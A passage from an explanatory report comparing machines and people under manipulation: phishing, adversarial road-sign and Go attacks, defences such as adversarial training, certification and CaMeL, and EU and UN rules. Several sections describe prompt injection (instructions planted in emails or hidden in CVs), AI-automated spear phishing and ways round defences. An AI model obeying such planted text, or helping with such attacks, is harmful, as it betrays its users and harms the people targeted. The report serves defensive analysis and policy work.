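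More encouragingly, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that regular simulated phishing emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, though it acknowledges that other factors may have contributed. Ho and colleagues warn that click rates can also fall because the later emails are less convincing. Even in the programme with the 52% reduction, at least 35.5% of employees fell for an email at some point. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) likewise concludes that many employees will eventually fall for phishing emails if they keep receiving them.

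AI has made good phishing emails very cheap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of people clicked on personalised emails that AI had researched and written, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked on ordinary scam emails. The study estimates that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives the cost of generating a tailored email as 0.2 to 0.4 cents. If half the recipients clicked, the writing would cost the attacker less than a cent per click.

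The attacker would still have to find targets and get past the spam filter, and a click doesn't necessarily lead to a theft. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, about 12% of emails led to a click, but where the fake page asked for a password, only 3% of emails led someone to enter one.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares failure rates of 9% to 20% for people with rates above 97% for language models that handle email, but those models were running under instructions chosen to make them fail. In Gray Swan's benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, far less often than the holiday email fooled hospital staff. Neither comparison is fair, because the attacks differ, but together they show that language models aren't always easier to trick than people.

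### A missing sign and a changed name

Human drivers also depend on road signs. In February 1996, three teenagers in Hillsborough County, Florida, drove into a junction where the stop sign was down, and a truck hit their car and killed them. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter for removing the sign, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001.

Taking down a road sign misleads both people and machines, though a robotaxi with a map might do better than a visiting driver. A missing sign is more conspicuous than a pattern of tape computed to fool a machine, because local drivers may notice that the sign is gone and report it.

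Job applicants can game human judges too. In a study published in 2016, Sonia Kang and colleagues sent about 1,600 invented applications to US employers. About 10% of black applicants' résumés led to a callback when names and activities revealed the applicants' race, compared with about 25% when both were disguised. For Asian applicants, the figure rose from about 11.5% to 21%. The disguise had nothing to do with ability, so it was strategic gaming, although it countered the employers' prejudice and probably made their decisions fairer. It worked on many employers who decided separately, because people can share a bias even though they don't run on shared software.

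### Six points of comparison

| | Machines | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attack | Almost nothing for an email, but sometimes years of computing to develop | Under a cent to write a tailored email | Degree |
| Private rehearsal | Unlimited, if the attacker has a copy | Only on a rough model of people | Kind |
| Transfer to others | Complete between identical copies, uneven between different models | Partial | Kind for identical copies, otherwise degree |
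| Visibility to bystanders | Often low | Usually higher | Degree |
| Recovery after the error | Needs another sensor, a map or a person | Often possible with more time | Degree |
| Repair | One update can reach every copy | Slow and unreliable | Kind |

The *cost* of an attack depends more on the task than on whether a person or a machine performs it. Emails are cheap to send, whether a person or a machine reads them. On the road, removing a sign takes a few tools, and an infrared attack takes about $50 of equipment. Developing a new attack on a machine can be expensive, as it was for KataGo, but once the method is published, others can use it for much less.

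An attacker can rehearse in private on a copy of a program, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. Dezfouli and colleagues decided that training their program directly on people was unfeasible, because it would have needed too many games and people respond too slowly. They used a simulated player instead, which was a useful but imperfect substitute. The program steered the simulated player to the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. Better simulations would narrow that gap, but they still wouldn't give an attacker an exact copy of a particular person. Some machines are protected in a similar way. If a bank keeps its fraud detector on its own computers, an attacker has to practise where the bank can watch.

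*Transfer* between people is far from complete. The holiday email fooled only about 31% of hospital staff, even though they all worked for the same employer. Cars with identical software share their blind spots, but transfer between different models is more like transfer between people, as the car-park tests of stop-sign stickers showed.

That variety among people also makes attacks easier to notice, because those who see through a trick can warn the rest. Rozema and Davis looked at each pairing of an email with a group of staff, and found that in 36% to 55% of pairings somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it. A quick report gives the security team a chance to block the message. Ten thousand identical cars all share the same weakness, so any warning has to come from a person or a different system.

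People may be unable to see that something has been altered to fool a machine. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that interpret pictures. People who were shown a mix of altered and untouched images, and told to look for alterations, still judged 58% of the altered ones to be clean. Someone who wasn't looking would presumably miss more. Infrared light on a road sign is invisible to everyone nearby. Other attacks are obvious, such as a printed sign that tells a robot to drive on.

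People often recover from errors more easily than machines because they can look again and ask why something seems odd. Anderson and Shumailov point out in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that people and animals judge intentions and sense whether their surroundings are hostile. A dog, for example, can tell whether someone kicked it or stumbled over it. Elsayed's participants generally recognised the altered animals when they had more time, whereas even a very long search didn't always protect KataGo from the ring. People don't always recover in time. The Florida teenagers had no chance to, and fraud victims may realise what has happened only after the money has gone. Engineers can help machines recover by adding sensors that fail in different ways.

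Weaknesses are easier to repair in machines than in people. Once a manufacturer has a working fix, it can send it to every car. An employer can't do the same with staff, who can quit training after ten seconds. The hard part is finding a fix that covers more than the known attack, as the repeated repairs to KataGo showed.

The three differences of kind all arise because software, unlike people, can be copied exactly. An attacker can practise on one copy and use the result on all the others, and a manufacturer can repair every copy at once. The premise that people are harder to exploit is therefore strongest when a large fleet of identical machines has a flaw that has been discovered but not yet repaired, and an attacker can buy or download a copy. It is weakest on cost, since an attacker can now write a convincing email to a person for less than a cent.

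## How far can defences close the gap, and what do they cost?

A manufacturer can repair ten thousand identical cars overnight, but only after someone finds a repair that works. Engineers can make the model less prone to deliberately triggered errors, or design the rest of the system so that those errors do less harm.

### Training against an attacker

The best-studied way to harden a model is *adversarial training*, in which the developer keeps attacking the model during training and teaches it the right answer for each altered picture. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with writing the method as a min-max problem:

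min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f_θ the model with internal parameters θ, and L the measure of error. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ, no larger than ε, that maximises the error on x. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing θ to minimise the average of those worst errors. Ordinary training solves the outer problem with δ fixed at zero.

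Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it by changing the picture in several small steps that each raise the error. If a step takes the picture more than ε from the original, they bring it back within that limit. With ten steps per picture, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended image classifiers on standard sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 has small pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 categories. The attacker knows the model's workings and may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, or 4 on ImageNet.

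| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.8% | 0% | 94.8 |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.6% | 59.7% | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 76.5% | 0% | 76.5 |

Adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to attacks, but the best CIFAR-10 model still gets a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong. Progress has also been slow. The best 2019 model in the same ranking classifies 59.5% of attacked pictures correctly. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest models in the ranking date from 2024.

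### The price on ordinary pictures

The robust ImageNet model in the table beats the undefended one even on ordinary pictures because it is a larger and newer network. To isolate the effect of the defence, Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures ranged from 3.5 points in the easiest of four tests to 17.5 in the hardest. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, the only test in which every comparison used exactly the same design.

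But a buyer could also choose an undefended model of a different design, and the best one for CIFAR-10 classifies 99.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. Choosing the most robust model instead raises the error rate on ordinary pictures from 0.5% to 6.3%. If attacks always work on the undefended model, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures, according to the break-even formula.

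Making a classifier robust can lower its ordinary accuracy. A classifier might tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, which works 90% of the time, or by adding up hundreds of faint clues in the fur, which works 99% of the time. If an attacker can reverse every faint clue without exceeding ε, a robust classifier has to ignore the fur, and its accuracy falls to 90%. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues in which this trade-off is unavoidable, and other researchers who think better training can largely remove it. The average ordinary accuracy of defended ImageNet models did rise from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, though larger networks presumably account for some of that.

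The conflict arises only where ordinary accuracy depends on clues that the attacker can change. Correcting an ordinary fault, such as the one that makes stereo cameras misjudge striped objects, can reduce accidents and attacks together. (The gaming-aware scoring rule in Nairobi did pay a small price when nobody was gaming it.)

A model hardened against one kind of change may also become worse at coping with another. In one example, using 1,000 pictures with dense artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that an undefended classifier got 74.4% right, while three defended ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Although they add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of noise, blur and weather, that average would do little to reassure a carmaker whose customers drive in fog.

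### What a certificate proves

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find a change that the developer's search missed. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the usual score, certified accuracy, as the share of pictures that a model labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way under any change up to that size.

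One way to get such a proof is randomised smoothing. The system makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote by much. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate a 2019 theorem by Cohen and colleagues that makes this exact. If the leading answer gets a share p_a of the votes and the runner-up a share p_b, no change smaller than

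r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies come out as "stop sign", while the other 1% come out as "speed limit". The two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so r is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The size of a change, for comparison with r, is calculated by squaring the change in each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. An ImageNet classifier typically receives about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over them can alter each by only 0.003, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The certificate rules out every such attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

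The certificate doesn't rule out an attack with a sticker. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is already outside the certificate. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by half the scale has a distance of about 43. Such a sticker may still fail to fool the classifier, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. A guarantee against stickers would need a different definition of a permitted change, such as any alteration inside a square of a given size.

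Proving robustness is even harder for text. An attacker can add "forward this to the address below" to an email and leave the rest untouched. That instruction can't usefully be called a tiny change, so a proof that covered three misspelt words would not cover it.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 79% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and 64% certified accuracy for changes up to 1.0, but they tested only 100 pictures and had to classify 10,000 noisy copies of each. Because the vote uses only a sample of possible noisy copies, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that makes certification nearly ten times faster.

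Hu and colleagues avoid both the sampling and the uncertainty by building a network whose output provably can't change faster than its input, so no small change can overturn the leading answer if it is far enough ahead. This guarantee is absolute, but it lowers accuracy more. Their largest network, with two billion parameters, gets 41.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right and has 22.4% certified accuracy for changes up to 1.0. A version trained for changes about a seventh as large scores 57.0% and 41.2%.

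### Testing with attackers who know the defence

Without a proof, the evidence for a defence is only as good as the attacks that failed against it. Some defences work by making the gradient useless, so the attacker's search finds no direction that increases the error and stops. Harmful changes still exist, and other search methods can find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Auto-ART* reports that even TRADES, a well-known successor to Madry's method, masks gradients under some settings.

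Stronger attacks can lower a defence's measured accuracy even when it doesn't mask gradients. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of defended ImageNet classifiers under a single 100-step attack and under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Eleven of them scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. One of the eleven led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under the single attack but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

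AutoAttack is the same for every model, whereas a real attacker can look for the weak point in a particular defence. Testers therefore need *adaptive attacks*, designed with full knowledge of the defence. Croce and colleagues accept results from such attacks and aim to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. They generally exclude defences that rely on randomness or give no usable gradient, because these often just make the standard attacks harder to run. Researchers reported in 2025 that many published defences for language models failed against attacks designed for them. The defended Go programs also failed against newly trained opponents.

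Adaptive tests, which tailor attacks to the defence, take time and skill. An unsuccessful attack proves little, since a more skilled attacker may succeed. But a company that tests only with old attacks learns only how its product copes with attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

### Hardening a driver-assistance system

OpenPilot is driver-assistance software that works with more than 300 car models. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car in front. They altered the part of each video frame showing that car, then tried several defences. The table gives results for their strongest attack. A negative error means that the car in front seemed closer than it was.

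| Defence | Average error within 20 m | Average error at 60–80 m | Extra time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 0.02 s |
| Random resizing and noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 0.02 s |
| Repair by an image generator | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |

At 50 mph, a car travels between 22 and 45 metres while the image generator repairs one frame, so that defence is too slow for road use for now. Adversarial training looks best because the extra work is done before the network is used. But when random noise was the only thing added to the frames, the retrained network underestimated the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away by about 43 metres on average, while the original network was almost exact. The retrained network's other errors at that range were below two metres, so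 the 43-metre error may be specific to one training run, but braking in response to such an error could still cause a collision.

The researchers appear to have reused attack images computed against the original network, so the figures probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the retraining.

### Sensors that fail separately

A car can also avoid an accident after its camera has been fooled. Two members of that team worked on *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which assumed that the attack had worked and measured what could still prevent an accident. In a driving simulator, the researchers fed OpenPilot the kinds of error that a pattern on the car ahead or on the road surface would cause. Without protection, every run ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane.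 The table shows the share of those accidents that each measure prevented.

| Protection | False distance | False steering path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking that relies on the fooled camera | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, plus limits on the software's commands | 45% | 46% | 38% |
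| Driver, command limits and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The same brakes prevented a fifth of the accidents or all of them, depending on where they got their data. An independent sensor can help even if it is no harder to fool than the camera, as long as the same trick won't work on both, and nobody has to predict the attack. But braking helped much less when the attack pushed the car out of its lane, because it can't correct bad steering.

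Adding protections sometimes made things worse. Under the combined attack, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver with every other measure prevented only 52%. Chen and colleagues blame the automatic brakes, which overrode the driver. Their results suggest the command limits were another cause, since the driver prevented the fewest accidents, 38%, with those limits and no automatic braking.

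The study used simulations in which the driver followed fixed rules, and it gives no figure for needless braking. The extra sensor also adds to the cost of every car. Still, emergency braking is already common, so many manufacturers would be changing the data that an existing system receives.

If the software blends camera and radar readings into one estimate, a false camera reading can distort that estimate. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers, that combining sensors can amplify an attack's effects. Brakes that act on their own sensor avoid this problem.

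Using maps involves a similar design choice. A car that stops when either its map or its camera shows a stop sign is hard to fool by hiding a sign but easy to stop with a fake one. Requiring both to show the sign has the opposite effect, and the car would then ignore a real temporary sign that isn't on its map. Checks over time involve the same compromise, as the cars that remember signs showed. Carmakers usually have to decide which error is worse, and for stop signs it is normally failing to stop.

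### Limits on what outside text can do

The equivalent for a software agent is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and to restrict what the agent can do when that happens. Structural limits can make some outcomes impossible however persuasive the text is, while filters and training only make successful attacks rarer.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails or web pages but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending a private file to an address found in a stranger's email. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the system completed 77% of tasks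 with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

So the protection prevented the agent from doing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise do. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where, and a bad rule leaves the agent open to attack. The design doesn't protect the content of an answer either, so an email can still cause the second model to write a false summary, which may be all the attacker wants.

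Some useful tasks conflict with the separation. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever the email from the builder says", the email has to determine the actions. The usual safeguard is to ask a person to approve each action, which works only while the person is paying attention. In the driving simulator, a driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents from false steering, but one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

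A user who approves an agent's actions has a duller task. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user sees a bad request about once every 50 days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the agent asks only before it pays a new recipient or deletes something permanently, the user may see two requests a week and has a fair chance of noticing a strange one. But the agent then does everything else without review, so the designer has to be confident that none of those other actions could be very harmful.

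## What do AI and vehicle rules require on resistance to manipulation?

In Europe, the legal requirements for developers depend on the product. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, applies in full to software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle regulations, which governments negotiate at the United Nations.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These can include AI for credit assessment, recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an update from Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lives.

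Accuracy is the counterpart of the average error rate. The terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" are confusing because lawyers and engineers divide them up differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte and colleagues, explains that machine-learning researchers call robustness adversarial or non-adversarial, depending on whether someone causes the problem deliberately. The Act's robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate manipulation comes under cybersecurity. EU law therefore treats resistance to attackers as a cybersecurity requirement, even though engineers would call it a robustness requirement.

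Paragraph 5, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to build high-risk systems that withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. These include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (also called adversarial examples), tampering with training data and extracting confidential information.

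The measures have to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider doesn't have to show that every attack fails. *Article 15*, a guide to the provision by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the strength of a system's security among the points that need a judgement in context rather than a yes-or-no answer. Fines for non-compliance can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

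Article 15 covers measuring ordinary accuracy more fully than measuring resistance to attack. Paragraph 2, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". That phrase might include an attack success rate, but the paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but not its resistance to attack. A buyer could therefore compare two systems' average error rates without learning how easily either could be exploited, as could easily have happened with the two models that misread printed signs.

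### Is a borrower who games a score an attacker?

A lender in the EU might score people by their phone use, and an applicant might make extra calls to get a bigger loan. She is a third party, because she works for neither the lender nor the software's developer. It is less clear whether she is "unauthorised". If the word refers to access, she is authorised, because the lender invited her to apply. If it refers to permission to alter the system's output, it could cover anyone who tries to influence a score. For the requirement to apply, she must also be exploiting a vulnerability, but if the lender's rule rewards frequent callers, the lender has arguably just applied it.

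A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), points towards the narrower reading. It is meant to help companies comply with paragraph 5, and it defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. Making phone calls does none of these things to the lender's software, at least in any ordinary sense. The draft also takes a definition of cybersecurity from the Act's introductory recitals, which refer to "malicious third parties", a description that fits few people who want a larger loan.

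An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is much easier to classify. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes, to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use. White text with an instruction to recommend the candidate fits that definition. A candidate who only adds fashionable keywords probably isn't attacking anything, although they too want an interview and may get one they don't deserve.

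Gaming could still put the lender in breach of Article 15, because the lender's system has to remain appropriately accurate throughout its life, whatever causes its accuracy to fall. If a lender's errors rose once borrowers had worked out its rule, as happened with the standard rule in Nairobi, a regulator could object without deciding whether the borrowers were attackers. No court has chosen between these readings, since the duties don't apply yet.

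### The delay and the draft standard

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain products. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws. Danish Standards explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

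The standard on attacks isn't ready. CEN and CENELEC opened prEN 18282 to comment in May 2026, until 30 July, and forecast publication on 12 January 2027. If they meet that date, companies will have less than eleven months to apply it before the first deadline. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a product built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

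The draft calls for providers to identify a system's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, choose measures against each kind of attack, and test them. Its clauses on adversarial testing cover which attacks to try and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge, both parts of a threat model. According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate all the risks, and the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

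The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, where a maximum attack success rate would go. The clause can't be long, because the table of contents lists four other headings on the same page. The standard has to cover credit scoring, exam marking and much else, so a short clause is unlikely to set a separate limit for each. Presumably providers will have to set most limits themselves.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to software. Under its Article 12, if such a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting these requirements counts as meeting the security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the product's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This doesn't apply to Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

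The draft standard also borrows the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of cybersecurity risk, which combines the size of a loss with the probability of the incident that causes it. A provider that follows this definition has to estimate the probability of an attack, which terrorism analysts have argued about for years. A provider that puts it near zero can justify doing very little.

### Why cars are treated separately

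Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. An annex to the AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the older law. Section B covers products with their own approval systems, including cars and aircraft. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for these products, but manufacturers don't have to meet Article 15. The Act made this change by amending the vehicle laws. Its full title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the main vehicle-approval regulation among the laws it amends.

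The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Machinery probably includes many of the robots that a printed sign could one day mislead. So the provision that names adversarial examples now applies directly to software that reads CVs, but not to robotaxis and probably not to many robots.

### Security approval for cars

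UN Regulation 155 is the main security rule for cars. It applies to nearly all road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, whether or not they drive themselves. In 2023, 58 parties to the underlying treaty were applying it. The consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), sets out two stages.

First, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes by which it finds risks, tests protections and watches for attacks. These processes must cover a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The certificate is valid for at most three years.

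Then the manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, take proportionate measures against the risks it finds, and test whether those measures work. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored a threat on the regulation's list or didn't test enough. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's reporting or response is inadequate.

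This is better suited to dealing with attackers who adapt than a single test before sale. A protection that worked at approval but fails against a later attack no longer satisfies the regulation, and the manufacturer has to fix it within a reasonable time.

A British paper points out a gap in the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers have to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer. Someone who broke into the operator's computers might be able to send commands to its cars. The paper suggests that manufacturers should identify such risks and tell operators what security they need.

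### Does a sticker count as a cyberattack?

Most of the threats on the list involve breaking into something, such as a server, a software update or a diagnostic port. Someone who puts tape on a stop sign doesn't touch the car. Three entries come closest to covering it:

| Threat on the list | Why it might cover an altered sign | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of messages or data that the vehicle receives | A false sign gives the car false data | The heading is "communication channels", and the examples are radio messages and satellite positioning |
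| Accepting information from an untrusted source | Anyone can put up a sign | It comes under the same heading |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | A camera is a sensor | The heading is about connectivity, and the tape doesn't interfere with the camera |

A laser that adds false points to a lidar image fits the third entry better, because the attacker sends pulses into the sensor. The infrared torch that altered speed limits is harder to classify, since it shone on the sign and not into the camera.

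A later supplement didn't settle the matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) describes the supplement's purpose as improving the explanations and examples of spoofing threats. All 35 parties present voted for it, and it took effect in January 2024. The examples in the current text are still electronic: false messages between vehicles, false satellite signals, and one attacker posing as many vehicles. A car can check a cryptographic signature to find out who sent a message, but it can't check a stop sign this way because the sign has no signature.

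The list is only a minimum, and manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm someone, and a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit. Tape that makes a car ignore a stop sign fits both definitions. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", without explaining what makes a threat a cyber threat. A manufacturer could argue that tape isn't a cyber threat. The approval authority could reply that the camera and its computer are electronic components, and that somebody designed the tape to fool them.

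The authority would have the better argument, because the definition of risk depends on harm and doesn't require a break-in. But winning the argument might not achieve much, because the measures only have to be proportionate. Without a well-documented injury, a manufacturer could rate the risk as low and do nothing more.

### Four standards and a gap between them

Engineers get most of their detailed guidance from industry standards. A footnote to Regulation 155 gives the first three standards below as examples of what an authority's assessors should know. The fourth is newer and deals with AI.

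| Standard | What it covers | How a taped stop sign fits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faulty electronics | Badly, since nothing has broken |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering, from design to scrapping | Well, if engineers regard the tape as a cyberattack |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when everything works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation | The misreading fits, but cybersecurity threats are outside its scope |
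| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including errors in their output | The misreading fits as an AI error |

ISO 21448 suits the stereo cameras that misjudge striped objects, because a fence can trigger the fault without an attacker. Tape on a sign is harder to assign, because the safety team may regard it as an attack and leave it to the security team, which, following its own standard, looks mainly at electronics and networks. Qi and colleagues found a similar split between safety and security experts elsewhere.

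BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, a newer guidance document, covers the design and testing of self-driving cars and also outlines cybersecurity considerations.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for cars that do all the driving. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the rules can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that they would take effect in roughly a month. The rules will become UN Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

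The regulation requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the human crash record includes crashes by people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

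Manufacturers have to show that they meet this benchmark with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is acceptably safe. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Authorities check whether the manufacturer has considered all reasonably foreseeable conditions. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer monitors them and reports significant safety events.

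The drafters chose to rely more on judgement than on fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explains in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the rules depend more on management systems, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's account, also contrasts this approach with explicit performance metrics.

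Taken literally, the human benchmark could already require resistance to some attacks. A competent and careful driver stops at a stop sign with tape on it, so a car that drives through has performed worse than that driver in that situation, however good its average record. The "human-robust" standard that Tseng and colleagues proposed for Go programs is based on a similar idea.

Whether the regulation works this way depends partly on how manufacturers apply the benchmark. Guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 would have them explain their method, and would allow more than one. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare the system with a reference driver or look at particular behaviours. The car passes if the comparison covers only ordinary traffic, but the tape affects the result if the comparison includes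 a tampered sign.

It also depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. Stickers and graffiti on road signs are common, so a manufacturer can hardly ignore them. A pattern computed to fool one particular network is foreseeable in general, since researchers have published such attacks for years, but nobody can list all the patterns in advance. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission proposal for judging whether a manufacturer has tested enough. The proposal covers the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but has no separate heading for deception.

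In the same collection, the engineering association SAE suggested that a performance problem that appears after a car goes on sale should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This makes sense for accidents, but a flaw that only an attacker would trigger has a frequency of about zero until someone uses it, and then it may occur at dozens of junctions in one night. An analyst who relied on past frequency would discover the risk too late.

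### Cyber threats, misuse and instructions from the police

The new regulation requires cybersecurity and safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the system is driving, which protects against misuse by people inside the car but wouldn't stop someone outside from using a poster to fool the system.

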